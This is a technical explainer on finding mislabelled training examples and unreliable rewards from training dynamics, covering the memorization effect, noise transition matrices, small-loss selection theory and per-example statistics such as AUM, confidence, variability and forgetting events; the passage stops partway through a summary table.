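# Detecting unreliable labels and rewards from training dynamics

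## How wrong labels show up during training

In supervised learning, a model learns from labeled examples, such as photographs with the names of what they show. Some labels are wrong because annotators misread blurry pictures, or because programs that collect images from the web take the labels from nearby text. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) lists estimates for several public datasets, including about 38% wrong labels in Clothing1M, a collection of a million clothing images, and about 20% in the food pictures of Food-101N.

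Rechecking every example by hand takes a lot of work. It takes less work to examine the training dynamics, the record of how a model's loss, prediction or success on each example changes over training. Neural networks usually fit correct labels sooner than wrong ones, so this record gives evidence about whether each given label (the label attached to an example in the dataset) is correct. The same reasoning applies, though less easily, to the human preferences and automatic rewards that developers use to train language models.

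### One photograph through training

Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 training photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Suppose one photograph shows a truck, but its given label is "ship". For every photograph, the network outputs ten probabilities, one for each class, that add up to one. Call the probability it assigns to the given label *p*. The loss measures how badly the prediction matches the given label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −ln *p*, which is zero when the network is certain of the given label and large when *p* is close to zero.

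Training lowers the average loss in small steps. At each step, the network processes the next mini-batch, often 128 photographs, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss on those photographs. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch, which here takes 391 updates, and a run may last 200 epochs.

The numbers in this example are invented but typical. Before training, the network gives the truck labelled "ship" a probability of about 0.10 for each of the ten classes, so the loss is 2.30. By epoch 5 the network has learned from thousands of other photographs what trucks look like. It gives "truck" 0.90 and "ship" 0.02, which raises the loss to 3.91, while the loss on a correctly labelled truck has fallen to about 0.11. By epoch 20 the network gives "ship" 0.50 (loss 0.69), and by epoch 50 it gives "ship" 0.98 (loss 0.02). At that point the two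 trucks have similar losses, although one has the wrong label.

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss explains this pattern. For each example, the gradient with respect to the network's score for a class is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the given label and 0 for every other class. At the start, both trucks have a gradient of about 0.10 − 1 = −0.90 on their given labels, and the network learns the correct labels first because there are more of them and they agree. At epoch 5, the gradient is only −0.10 for the correctly labelled truck but −0.98 for the mislabelled one. As the gradients from correctly labelled examples shrink, the mislabelled examples come to dominate the updates, and the network memorizes them one by one.

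### Kinds of wrong label

The noise rate is the share of examples whose given label is wrong. Two datasets with the same rate can behave very differently, depending on which classes are mislabeled as which. Researchers describe this with a noise transition matrix *T*, in which the entry *T*<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that an example of true class *i* carries the label *j*. Each row adds up to one, and the diagonal holds the probabilities of a correct label. The table shows three such matrices, with invented values, for the classes automobile, truck and ship. Each cell lists the probabilities of these three labels in that order.

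| True class | Symmetric noise | Pair noise | Mostly look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.70, 0.30, 0 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 |
| Truck | 0.15, 0.70, 0.15 | 0, 0.70, 0.30 | 0.28, 0.70, 0.02 |
| Ship | 0.15, 0.15, 0.70 | 0.30, 0, 0.70 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.97 |

Symmetric noise spreads each class's errors evenly over the other classes, so with *K* classes and noise rate ε, every off-diagonal entry is ε/(*K* − 1). Pair noise sends all of a class's errors to one other class. The overall noise rate is the average of 1 − *T*<sub>ii</sub>, weighted by how common each class is. If the classes are equally common, it is 30% for the first two matrices and about 19% for the last, even though the last mislabels only 3% of ships but 30% of trucks.

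Pair noise is harder to learn from than symmetric noise. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) gives the arithmetic for five classes. Under 50% symmetric noise, the true label is still 37.5 percentage points more common than each wrong one (50% against 12.5%). Under 45% pair noise, the gap is only 10 points. Above 50% pair noise, the wrong label is the majority, so no method can recover the true class without further assumptions.

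Real annotators make instance-dependent errors, meaning that the chance of a wrong label depends on the example. They mislabel a blurred truck more often than a sharp one, whereas a single matrix gives every truck the same chance of error. To measure this, Wei and colleagues paid three workers per photograph to relabel the CIFAR-10 training set. A single worker's labels were wrong 17 to 18% of the time, and a majority vote of three reduced that to 9%. Workers confused automobiles and trucks in roughly 25 to 30% of cases. When the team sorted the images of each class into five clusters by visual features, the errors differed between clusters far more than they would under a single matrix. The team also published a "worst" set, which uses a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one, so 40% of its labels are wrong. This set is a useful stress test, but an annotation project would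 not produce it unintentionally.

Some of these errors are debatable. In CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, photos of a man holding a flatfish usually have the official label "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man".

Open-set noise is a different problem because the true class is not among the options. An image search for a car model may return a picture of something that isn't a car, so *T* has no row for it. For *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) built a benchmark that contains such errors. They collected about 800,000 human judgements on 212,588 web images, then replaced some images in two clean datasets with wrongly labelled web images, at ten noise levels from 0 to 80%.

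Noise percentages in this literature also aren't always comparable. Some experimenters replace a label with a random class, which may be the correct one, so "40% corrupted" in a ten-class dataset means 36% of the labels are wrong. Jiang and colleagues exclude the correct class, so their percentages are true noise rates.

### The two findings behind the method

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much a standard network could memorize by replacing all the labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones and leaving the training settings unchanged. Their small Inception network, a common image-recognition design, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on test images, close to the 10% expected from guessing. With the true labels and no added safeguards against overfitting, the same network scored 85.75%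 on the test images. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. It still fitted 91.18% with two standard safeguards, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

Random labels have no relation to the pictures, so a network that fits them must have memorized them. Zhang and colleagues also corrupted varying fractions of the CIFAR-10 labels, and the networks fitted the training set perfectly every time. The loss at the end of a long run is therefore nearly useless for finding wrong labels. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) reports a similar result for a more modern ResNet18, which approached perfect accuracy on the given CIFAR-10 labels at every level of symmetric noise tested.

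If wrong labels leave a trace, it must be in the order in which a network fits its examples. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) studied this order in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. In one experiment, they trained a network for one epoch from 100 random starting points and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, the network classified many examples correctly nearly every time and others incorrectly nearly every time, while the examples differed much less on random data. Real data therefore contains shared patterns that a network learns within the first epoch, and some examples fit those patterns better than others.

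In a second experiment, they replaced between 20% and 80% of the training data with noise, either in the images or in the labels. With random labels, accuracy on clean validation images peaked before the network reached high accuracy on its training labels, then fell as it fitted the rest. The learned function grew more complicated over the same period, which they measured by the share of images whose predicted class they could change by altering the pixels imperceptibly. Dropout slowed the memorization of random labels considerably while reducing performance on real data only slightly. The tendency to fit common, consistent patterns first and individual wrong labels later is now known as the memorization effect.

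Arpit and colleagues inferred the order of learning from average accuracy. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) observed it directly in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* by tracking the mislabelled examples separately. They flipped 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels, and their network first predicted the *true* class for many of the mislabelled photographs, then switched to the wrong label. They also proved that a simple linear classifier does the same on two overlapping clouds of points, so the behaviour doesn't require a deep network.

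Later papers measured when networks switch from predicting true labels to memorizing wrong ones. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), simple fully connected networks at epoch 5 predicted the true label for 96% of corrupted examples when 20% of labels were corrupt, and for 83% when 80% were. Memorization began around epochs 10 to 12 and was half complete by epochs 18 to 23. In *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (2021), a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise had memorized almost all the wrong labels by epoch 50. The theory has also moved beyond linear models. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that, under stated conditions on the data, a two-layer network first assigns every example to its true class, including the mislabelled ones,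 and only afterwards fits wrong labels.

### Where the order weakens or reverses

Most of this evidence comes from artificial noise, but Wei and colleagues found that a network memorizes human errors more readily than artificial ones with the same transition matrix, presumably because people mislabel images that really are ambiguous. With the "worst" label set, in which 40% of labels are wrong, ordinary training reached 77.7% test accuracy, 9 points lower than with matching artificial noise.

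Jiang and colleagues confirmed both earlier findings on symmetric noise, but on web noise the gap between best and final validation accuracy shrank, and on a dataset of car models it nearly vanished. They concluded that networks "may not learn patterns first" on such noise. That conclusion goes slightly beyond what they measured, because they also found that web noise harms overall accuracy less, and a network that memorizes harmless errors late would also show a small drop. The result does undermine using a fall in validation accuracy to tell when memorization has started.

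*When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) gives a second reason to drop that habit. When a fifth of the cat and dog photographs used for training had random labels, the deeper networks at the two larger sizes reached their lowest test error only after fitting all of those labels.

In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), two-layer networks learning modular arithmetic reversed the usual order, fitting the wrong labels before the correct ones. Each update used the whole dataset, and the paper's explanation is that a single wrong label can then influence the update more than a single correct one. Yet language models learning ordinary addition followed the usual order in *Reason to Rote* (2025). Given the false training item 3012 + 2473 = 7143, they first learned to answer 5485, the correct sum, and memorized 7143 later. Arithmetic alone therefore doesn't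 explain the reversal, and the training procedure probably matters. Outside standard image classification, it is worth planting some known errors to see when the model fits them.

### From late fitting to a suspect label

The working assumption is that an example the model learns late, or learns and then forgets, probably has a wrong label. Instability is evidence of this because updates on a truck mislabelled as "ship" push the model's prediction for it towards "ship", while updates on other trucks push it back towards "truck".

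Networks are also slow to fit difficult examples whose labels are correct. In data with no added noise, Arpit and colleagues found examples that the network got wrong from nearly every starting point. The loss on a correctly labeled photo of a truck stays high if the truck is half hidden or seen from above, because few other training images resemble it. Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 labels are wrong, and the network fits all of those late, along with one in ten of the correct ones. The late group then holds 5,000 wrong labels and 4,500 correct ones. Discarding it would remove all the wrong labels, but also nearly as many correct examples, and these would be the rare cases most useful for training the model. A network can also fit a wrong label early if the image resembles the class it was wrongly given. How reliably late fitting indicates a wrong label depends on the noise and on when fitting is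 measured.

A reward can be wrong in the same way as a label. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes a response to a problem, such as a mathematics question, and a verifier (a program such as an answer checker or a test suite) assigns the reward. If the checker does not recognize 1/2 as 0.5, a correct response gets no reward, which is a false negative. If a test suite has gaps, a broken program can get full reward, which is a false positive. Both errors push the model in the wrong direction, as a wrong label does. However, a mislabelled photograph keeps the same label throughout training, while a language model writes new responses each time it returns to a problem. The natural measure to track is therefore the model's success rate on the problem, rather than its loss on one fixed answer.

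For both labels and rewards, the first step is to estimate the rate and type of noise, ideally by relabelling a random sample by hand. The rate determines how many examples to distrust, and the type determines how well their losses will separate from the rest. The training dynamics need to be recorded from the first epoch, because the network can already be memorizing errors by the tenth. The next step is to select which examples to keep and train on those, though many methods alternate between selection and training within every mini-batch. Finally, both the kept and the rejected examples need to be checked against verified labels. A falling training loss is not a substitute for this check, because the loss also falls when a network memorizes errors.

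## When a small loss indicates a correct label

Whether wrong labels have larger losses than correct ones depends largely on which classes annotators confuse, and how often. Someone who has estimated the noise transition matrix *T* from a hand-checked sample can therefore work out before filtering whether the loss is likely to separate wrong labels from correct ones. This check is based on a result in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (Gui, Wang and Tian, 2021).

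### From the noise matrix to the loss

The proof assumes that each image has exactly one true class and that the chance of each wrong label depends only on the true class (class-conditional noise). It also assumes that the network minimizes the *expected* cross-entropy, as if it had unlimited capacity and unlimited noisy data.

Suppose annotators label 70% of the trucks in such a supply "truck" and 30% "ship". The photographs contain no information about which label each one received, so the network does best by predicting the proportions. If it gives "truck" a probability of 0.95 and "ship" 0.05, its average loss on trucks is 0.93, because the loss is large on the 30% labelled "ship". The average loss reaches its minimum, 0.61, when the probabilities are 0.70 and 0.30.

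In general, the expected loss on an image of true class *i* is −Σ<sub>k</sub> *T*<sub>ik</sub> ln *p*<sub>k</sub>, where *p*<sub>k</sub> is the probability the network gives to class *k*. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the loss is smallest when the ratio *T*<sub>ik</sub>/*p*<sub>k</sub> is the same for every *k*. Each row of *T* also adds up to one, so the ratio is 1 and *p*<sub>k</sub> = *T*<sub>ik</sub>. The ideal network therefore outputs row *i* of *T* for every image of class *i*.

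A correctly labeled example with given label *k* has loss −ln *T*<sub>kk</sub>, and an example with the same given label but true class *i* has loss −ln *T*<sub>ik</sub>. The correctly labeled example has the smaller loss if *T*<sub>kk</sub> is larger than *T*<sub>ik</sub>. Gui and colleagues require each diagonal entry of *T* to exceed every other entry in its row and column, which they call the diagonally-dominant condition.

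The row condition makes the network's top prediction the true class, while the column condition puts the losses in the right order. With three or more classes, the row condition can hold without the column condition. Suppose annotators label 55% of automobiles correctly and the other 45% as trucks. They label 40% of trucks correctly, 30% as automobiles and 30% as ships, and they label every ship correctly. Each diagonal entry is the largest in its row, so the ideal network classifies every image correctly. Yet an automobile labelled "truck" has a loss of 0.80, while a real truck labelled "truck" has a loss of 0.92. Small-loss selection, which treats the examples with the lowest loss as correctly labelled and trains on those, would select the mislabelled automobiles before the correctly labelled trucks. High accuracy on clean test images therefore doesn't prove that the loss ranks the labels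 correctly.

### How much error the ranking tolerates

No real network reaches the ideal output, so a second theorem by Gui and colleagues allows each output probability to be off by up to ε. The network then gives the label a probability of at least *T*<sub>kk</sub> − ε on the correctly labeled example and at most *T*<sub>ik</sub> + ε on the mislabeled one. The correctly labeled example therefore still has the smaller loss if ε is less than half of *T*<sub>kk</sub> − *T*<sub>ik</sub>, and the two losses differ by at least ln[(*T*<sub>kk</sub> − ε)/(*T*<sub>ik</sub> + ε)]. The table applies these formulas to three kinds of noise.

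| Noise | Correct label: probability, loss | Wrong label: probability, loss | Error must stay below | Guaranteed loss gap if the error is 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair, 20% | 0.80, 0.22 | 0.20, 1.61 | 0.30 | 1.15 |
| Pair, 45% | 0.55, 0.60 | 0.45, 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Symmetric, 50%, ten classes | 0.50, 0.69 | 0.056, 2.89 | 0.22 | 1.57 |

Symmetric noise at 50% has more wrong labels than pair noise at 45%, but its losses are much easier to separate. Under pair noise, the competing entry in the column equals the noise rate, while under symmetric noise with ten classes it is only a ninth of the noise rate. The condition therefore holds under symmetric noise until 90% of the labels are wrong, but under pair noise only until 50% are. Close to that limit, a small prediction error can give a mislabelled example a smaller loss than a correctly labelled one. Under 45% pair noise, a network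 whose probabilities are off by 0.06 could assign "truck" a probability of 0.49 for a real truck and 0.51 for an automobile mislabelled as a truck.

The limit on ε is a worst case, and some pairs of examples stay in order even when ε exceeds it. Gui and colleagues expect that after warm-up (the initial epochs of training on all the data), a real network meets the limit for only part of the dataset. That supports selecting a subset cautiously rather than using the loss to divide the whole dataset.

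They tested the condition on CIFAR-10, using each example's loss averaged over 120 epochs. When 30%, 40%, 50% or 60% of labels were redrawn at random, the losses of correctly and wrongly labeled examples separated fairly well, even at 60%, where 54% of the labels were wrong. With pair noise, correctly labeled examples generally had smaller losses at 30% and 40%, but at 50% and 60% many wrongly labeled examples had smaller losses than correctly labeled ones, as the theory predicts. They also trained on a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the data, and found that more data widened the loss gap and made the selected set cleaner. They used the amount of data as a stand-in for closeness to the ideal network and did not measure ε, so this confirms the theorem's predicted trend but not its numerical limit.

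### Comparing only examples with the same given label

The theorem doesn't apply to comparisons between an example labelled "truck" and one labelled "cat", because their losses come from different columns of the matrix. Suppose annotators label only 40% of frogs correctly and spread the rest evenly over the nine other classes, while they label 45% of automobiles "truck" and nearly all trucks correctly. Every diagonal entry can still be the largest in its row and column. But a correctly labelled frog has a loss of 0.92, while an automobile labelled "truck" has a loss of 0.80. Discarding the examples with the highest losses across the whole dataset would therefore remove correctly labelled frogs before automobiles mislabelled as trucks.

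Gui and colleagues found the same problem in an experiment with more realistic errors, which labeled trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes, deer as horses, and cats and dogs as each other. The typical loss differed so much between classes that they selected examples separately within each given label.

### Estimating the matrix before filtering

Grouping the hand-checked sample by *true* class gives the rows of *T*, which are the shares of given labels within each group. Applying the condition then means comparing the diagonal entry in each column with the largest other entry in that column.

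Grouping by given label instead can be badly misleading when some classes are rare. In a dataset with 20,000 trucks and 1,000 ambulances, suppose annotators label 5% of the trucks and 90% of the ambulances as "ambulance". There are then 1,000 wrong "ambulance" labels and only 900 correct ones. But the column entries are 0.90 for ambulances and 0.05 for trucks, so the ideal loss is 0.11 for the correct labels and 3.00 for the wrong ones. This gap can make the wrong labels easy to remove even though they outnumber the correct ones.

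The sample has to be large enough to confirm the gap between two entries, which is 0.10 under pair noise at 45%. With 100 checked examples per true class, each entry has a standard error of about 0.05 and the difference has a standard error of 0.07, which is too large to confirm that gap. With 400 per class, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.035. Far fewer examples are enough when the noise rate is low or errors are spread over many classes.

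The assumption that every image clearly belongs to one class also matters. If a photograph looks equally like a truck and a ship, the network's ideal output is the average of the two classes' rows of the matrix. Suppose pair noise relabels 45% of automobiles as trucks, 45% of trucks as ships and 45% of ships as automobiles. A blurred truck that looks equally like a ship then gets a probability of 0.275 for "truck", so its correct label has a loss of 1.29. A clear automobile wrongly labelled "truck" has a loss of only 0.80. The wrong label therefore has the smaller loss, even though the matrix passes the check.

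### When the separation appears during training

The theorems of Gui and colleagues describe a network near an ideal minimum, but they don't establish when a real network gets close to it. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* analyzes training step by step in a much simpler setting with two classes. Each input consists of a signal vector, which is *μ* for one class and −*μ* for the other, and a noise vector, drawn at random for each example regardless of its class. Labels flip with a fixed probability below one half. The network has one trainable layer of filters, and each gradient descent step uses the whole dataset.

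The proof requires the noise vectors to have more dimensions than the square of the number of examples. Any two of them are then nearly orthogonal, so the network can memorize a single example by its noise vector. The analysis uses *γ* for how strongly the network has learned the signal and *ρ* for how strongly it has learned each example's noise vector. If an example is labelled correctly, both support the given label, and that label's score is roughly *γ* + *ρ*. If it is mislabelled, the signal supports the true class instead, and the given label's score is roughly *ρ* − *γ*.

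All the examples share the signal, so they all affect *γ*. Correct labels increase it and wrong ones decrease it, so it grows overall because most labels are correct. Each *ρ* grows only through its own example. Whether *γ* or the *ρ* values grow faster depends on *n* · SNR², where *n* is the number of examples and SNR is the length of the signal vector divided by the typical length of a noise vector. The proof requires this product to stay within constant bounds as the dataset grows. If it were too small, the network would learn the noise vectors first.

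At the end of the first stage, *γ* exceeds every *ρ*, so the score *s* is positive for all correct labels and negative for all wrong ones. The loss is ln(1 + e<sup>−s</sup>), which equals ln 2 (about 0.69) when *s* is zero, so every correct example has a loss below ln 2 and every mislabelled one has a loss above it. For example, if *γ* = 1 and *ρ* = 0.4, the loss is 0.22 for a correct example and 1.04 for a mislabelled one.

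In the second stage, the mislabelled examples still have large gradients, and their fingerprints keep growing. If *ρ* reaches 4 for one of them while *γ* is 1.5, its loss is only 0.08. The paper proves that the network ends up fitting a fixed fraction of the wrong labels, and that its test error is then at least half the smaller of the two flip rates. The test inputs in this proof reuse noise vectors from the training set to imitate misleading background features, so part of that error comes from how the test set is built.

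A loss of ln 2 (about 0.69) corresponds to a probability of one half, so it is a natural boundary between two classes. It should not be used as a fixed cut-off when there are more than two. With ten classes and 60% symmetric noise, the ideal loss of a correct label is 0.92, so a cut-off of 0.69 would reject every label.

The two stages also appear where the proof doesn't strictly apply. One experiment used 100 examples with noise vectors of 2,000 dimensions, well short of the 10,000 (the square of the sample size) that the proof would require. Accuracy on the wrong labels first fell to zero and then rose. The same happened when a standard image network learned to tell airplanes from automobiles with 20% of the labels flipped. The network first relied on features such as wings and outlines, and later on noise in the backgrounds.

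The theory gives no practical way to calculate when the first stage ends. The paper recommends using peak validation accuracy instead, but the web-noise results of Jiang and colleagues are a reason for caution.

In the first few updates, a network may also depart from the usual order of fitting correct labels before wrong ones. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, a network learned to read handwritten digits with 5% of the labels wrong, and each update used the whole dataset. After one update, it matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the correct ones. After two, it matched 6.5% of the wrong labels and 46.3% of the correct ones. The paper treats this as a brief reversal. The digit result is weaker evidence for a reversal than the paper's arithmetic experiments, because guessing among ten digits would match about 10% of the wrong labels. Whether or not the order reverses,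 losses from the first update or two are a poor basis for filtering.

### Errors that depend on the example

Neither analysis covers instance-dependent noise. Under such noise, the ideal network outputs a different row of probabilities for each photograph, and a matrix of class averages can pass the check even when individual examples fail it. Suppose annotators call 5% of ordinary automobiles trucks, but make the same mistake with 70% of those that resemble pickups. If one automobile in ten resembles a pickup, the average error is only 11.5%. A pickup-like automobile wrongly labelled "truck" has an ideal loss of 0.36, which is lower than the 0.69 of a correctly labelled but blurred truck that annotators get right half the time.

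A better algorithm alone cannot solve this problem, because if most annotators call these automobiles trucks, the dataset looks exactly like one in which they are trucks. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves that, without further assumptions, the best guarantee any method can offer includes an error proportional to the average noise rate. It concludes that learning from noisy samples requires either some clean samples or strong assumptions about the data.

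*Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) makes a strong assumption of this kind: for *every* example, the correct label is more likely than any single wrong one. The method keeps an example if the loss on its given label is below the average loss over all *K* possible labels for that image, so each image has its own threshold. That average is never less than ln *K*, so the method always keeps a correct label if the network gives the true class a probability above 1/*K*, which is a modest requirement.

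Rejecting wrong labels requires much more confident predictions. Suppose the network gives an image of a truck a probability of 0.60 for "truck", 0.30 for "ship" and 0.0125 for each of eight other classes. The average loss across the ten classes is 3.68, so the wrong label "ship", with a loss of 1.20, is well below the average and passes. Cheng and colleagues therefore add a term to the training loss, with weight *β*, that rewards confident predictions. They prove that for a suitable *β*, minimizing this loss on the noisy data is equivalent to minimizing the ordinary loss on clean data. With unlimited capacity and enough examples, the method then separates correct and wrong labels perfectly.

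A suitable *β* doesn't always exist. For every example and every wrong label, *β* must be at least the chance that the example receives that label, divided by how common the label is overall. With ten equally common labels, the suggested value of 2 is large enough only if no example has more than a 20% chance of receiving any particular wrong label. If annotators give a photograph the same wrong label 40% of the time, *β* must be at least 4. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that very noisy examples may need other treatment, such as removal.

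Checking whether the underlying assumption holds requires more than one label per example. Several independent annotators must label the same examples, and each example needs a trusted answer. The assumption fails on examples where the most common label is wrong, and the share of such examples indicates how far to trust a guarantee that depends on it.

### Pretrained networks and memorized labels

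The two-stage proof starts from small random weights, whereas most practical filtering now starts from a pretrained model that already recognizes many of the relevant features. The evidence that such models learn in a similar order is experimental. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a study by Tänzer and colleagues, who trained the language model BERT to find names in text with noisy labels and distinguished three phases they called fitting, settling and memorization. The paper also cites work by Kim and colleagues on methods that train only a small number of weights. They found these methods generally more robust than training the whole model at noise rates of 20 to 60%, and attributed this to a smaller capacity for memorization. A long settling phase would give a filter more time to work, but neither result guarantees one.

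Once a network has memorized its dataset, it no longer meets the conditions of either theory. Under 50% symmetric noise, the ideal network assigns a probability of 0.056 to a mislabelled example's given label. A network that has memorized that label assigns it a probability of nearly 1, so its error is about 0.94, which exceeds the permitted 0.22.

In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how well the loss still distinguishes wrong labels from correct ones after a network has fitted both. They trained two pretrained image networks for 40 epochs on the "worst" CIFAR-10 labels of Wei and colleagues. After two epochs, the loss clearly separated wrong labels from correct ones. By the end, the networks had fitted 99 to 100% of the wrong labels, and a randomly chosen wrong label had a larger loss than a randomly chosen correct one only 73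 to 76% of the time (chance is 50%). Flagging labels that disagreed with the network's prediction therefore found at most 1% of the wrong ones.

The pattern of the final network's gradients still contained evidence of the errors. Fitting a wrong label shrinks the example's gradient, but the gradient still shows which weights the example affects. A mislabelled cat activates the weights that respond to cats, while its label produces the error signal of another class. Li and colleagues scaled the gradients to the same size and compared each one's pattern with the average for each class. This ranked wrong labels as more suspicious than correct ones 94 to 96% of the time. No theorem like those above supports the method. Li and colleagues also found that the checkpoint saved after two epochs was easier to audit than the final model.

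## Choosing what to record for each example

An example's loss is more useful early in training than late, but the best epoch to measure it is hard to know in advance and differs between examples. Many filters therefore combine measurements from several epochs into one number per example.

The network already makes a prediction for every example in every epoch, so recording these predictions takes little extra computation, as long as the code tracks which example is which after shuffling. A separate pass over the data after each epoch gives less noisy measurements, because it uses the same weights for every example and leaves the images undistorted, but it adds roughly a third to the training time.

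### Loss at one epoch and over many

This invented example uses two photographs from a two-class dataset. The first is a hard clean example, meaning that its label is correct but the model learns it late. Over six epochs, the model gives this label probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.45, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.85. The second photograph has the wrong label, which gets 0.1, 0.1, 0.15, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9.

At epoch 6 the losses, −ln *p*, are 0.16 for the correct label and 0.11 for the wrong one, so a filter that uses only the last epoch would discard the correct label first. At epoch 3 the losses are 0.80 and 1.90, which would rank the two labels correctly. The mean loss over *T* epochs, −(1/*T*) Σ<sub>t</sub> ln *p*(*t*), is 0.76 for the correct label and 1.39 for the wrong one, so it also ranks them correctly, without requiring a choice of epoch.

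A single epoch can distort the mean because the loss has no upper limit. Suppose the network has fitted a correct label for many epochs, then in one epoch gives it a probability of 0.0001. That epoch adds 9.2 to the sum, more than the mislabelled photograph accumulated in all six epochs (8.3). An exponential moving average gives recent epochs more weight, so the effect of such a loss shrinks over time, but so does the effect of the early epochs, which provide most of the evidence.

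### Margins, confidence and variability

The loss depends only on the probability of the given label, not on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. Suppose a ten-class network gives "ship" 0.30 for two photographs labelled "ship". It spreads the remaining 0.70 evenly over the other nine classes for the first photograph, but gives "truck" 0.65 for the second. The loss is 1.20 for both, although the network favours a different label only for the second.

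Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*. Their statistic, usually shortened to AUM, uses logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. It is the logit of the given label minus the largest other logit, averaged over epochs:

AUM = (1/*T*) Σ<sub>t</sub> [*z*<sub>y</sub>(*t*) − max<sub>k≠y</sub> *z*<sub>k</sub>(*t*)]

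In the ship example, the margin for a single epoch is +1.35 for the first photograph and −0.77 for the second. A low average margin across epochs means some other class repeatedly scored higher than the given label.

How a filter uses the statistic can matter as much as the statistic itself. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (Pan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original AUM procedure trains until the first cut in the learning rate and then selects examples once. The paper's version selects again in every epoch and uses the noise rate to set the share of examples it keeps. On the "worst" human labels for CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 80.7% with the original procedure and 86.2% with the new version. Under 20% symmetric noise, the two were nearly equal (92.2% and 92.3%). Since the new version changed both the timing and the cut-off, the experiment doesn't show which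 change helped.

*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) uses two statistics, developed on text classification. Confidence is the mean probability that the model assigns to the given label over *T* epochs, *μ* = (1/*T*) Σ<sub>t</sub> *p*(*t*), and variability is the standard deviation of that probability, √[(1/*T*) Σ<sub>t</sub> (*p*(*t*) − *μ*)²]. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so one bad epoch can't dominate the mean as it can with the loss. Together, the two statistics are meant to separate examples that the model keeps getting wrong (low confidence, low variability), where labelling errors tend to be concentrated, from ambiguous examples, where the label's probability changes a lot between epochs (high variability).

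That reading depends on stopping before the network memorizes the wrong labels. In the six-epoch example, the mislabelled photograph has the higher variability, 0.30 against 0.23, because the network memorizes its label in the last two epochs. After three epochs, its variability is only 0.02.

### When the model learns and forgets

Other statistics use only whether the predicted class matches the given label, not the predicted probabilities. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni et al., 2019) counts forgetting events, which occur when a prediction matches the label in one epoch but not in the next. Examples with wrong labels tend to have more of these events because the network's fit to them is unstable.

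The count of forgetting events takes time to build up, because a network cannot forget a label it hasn't yet learned. A truck labelled "ship" that the network has always called "truck" has zero forgetting events, the same as an easy example that the network learned and never forgot. Examples that the network has never fitted therefore belong in a separate, highly suspicious group.

*Self-Filtering* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea over a short window. Before each epoch, the method drops any example whose prediction matched its label and then moved away within a three-epoch window. In the paper's tests with 40% noise, the F-score for selecting correct labels (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) averaged 0.97, compared with 0.75 for keeping every label. Training on CIFAR-10 took 2.4 hours, against 2.9 for Co-teaching, the two-network method of Han and colleagues. Like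 a count of forgetting events, the rule as written misses wrong labels that the network has never predicted.

Yuan, Feng and Liu (2023), in *Late Stopping*, recorded when the model first learns an example stably, defined as the first epoch *t* at which the prediction has matched the given label for *k* epochs in a row, from *t* − *k* + 1 to *t*. Requiring a run of matches prevents a single chance match from counting as learning. The method requires choosing *k* and training for a long time, since wrong labels can be identified only after the model has had time to fit most of the correct ones.

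Yuan and colleagues ranked 45,000 training images, 40% of them mislabelled, by the epoch at which the network learned each one and by loss. On CIFAR-100 with instance-dependent noise, 91.8% of the 5,000 images learned last had wrong labels. Of the 5,000 with the highest loss, only 42.6% did, barely more than random selection would give. On CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, the figures were 99.9% and 91.5%. Both rankings came from the same prolonged training, after which a single loss is least reliable, so the gap would probably be smaller if the loss were measured early. The full procedure, which retrains the network from scratch several times on a shrinking dataset, took 9.5 hours on CIFAR-100, compared with 3.3 hours for Co-teaching.

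None of these statistics reliably separates a wrong label from a rare but correct one, because a network learns both late. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) instead measures how quickly the network forgets each example. The procedure splits the data in two, trains on the first part until the network has fitted it, and then continues on the second part alone. For each example in the first part, it records the epoch from which the network permanently stops predicting the given label. The network forgets a memorized error quickly because nothing in the second part supports it, and forgets a rare correct example more slowly because the second part may contain similar ones. Scoring the whole dataset requires repeating the procedure with the parts swapped, so it takes far more compute than recording statistics during a run that is happening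 anyway.

The table applies the older single-run statistics to the six-epoch example. With two classes, the prediction matches the given label when that label's probability, *p*, is above one half, and the margin is ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)].

| Statistic | Kept per example during training | Hard clean | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at epoch 6 | One number | 0.16 | 0.11 |
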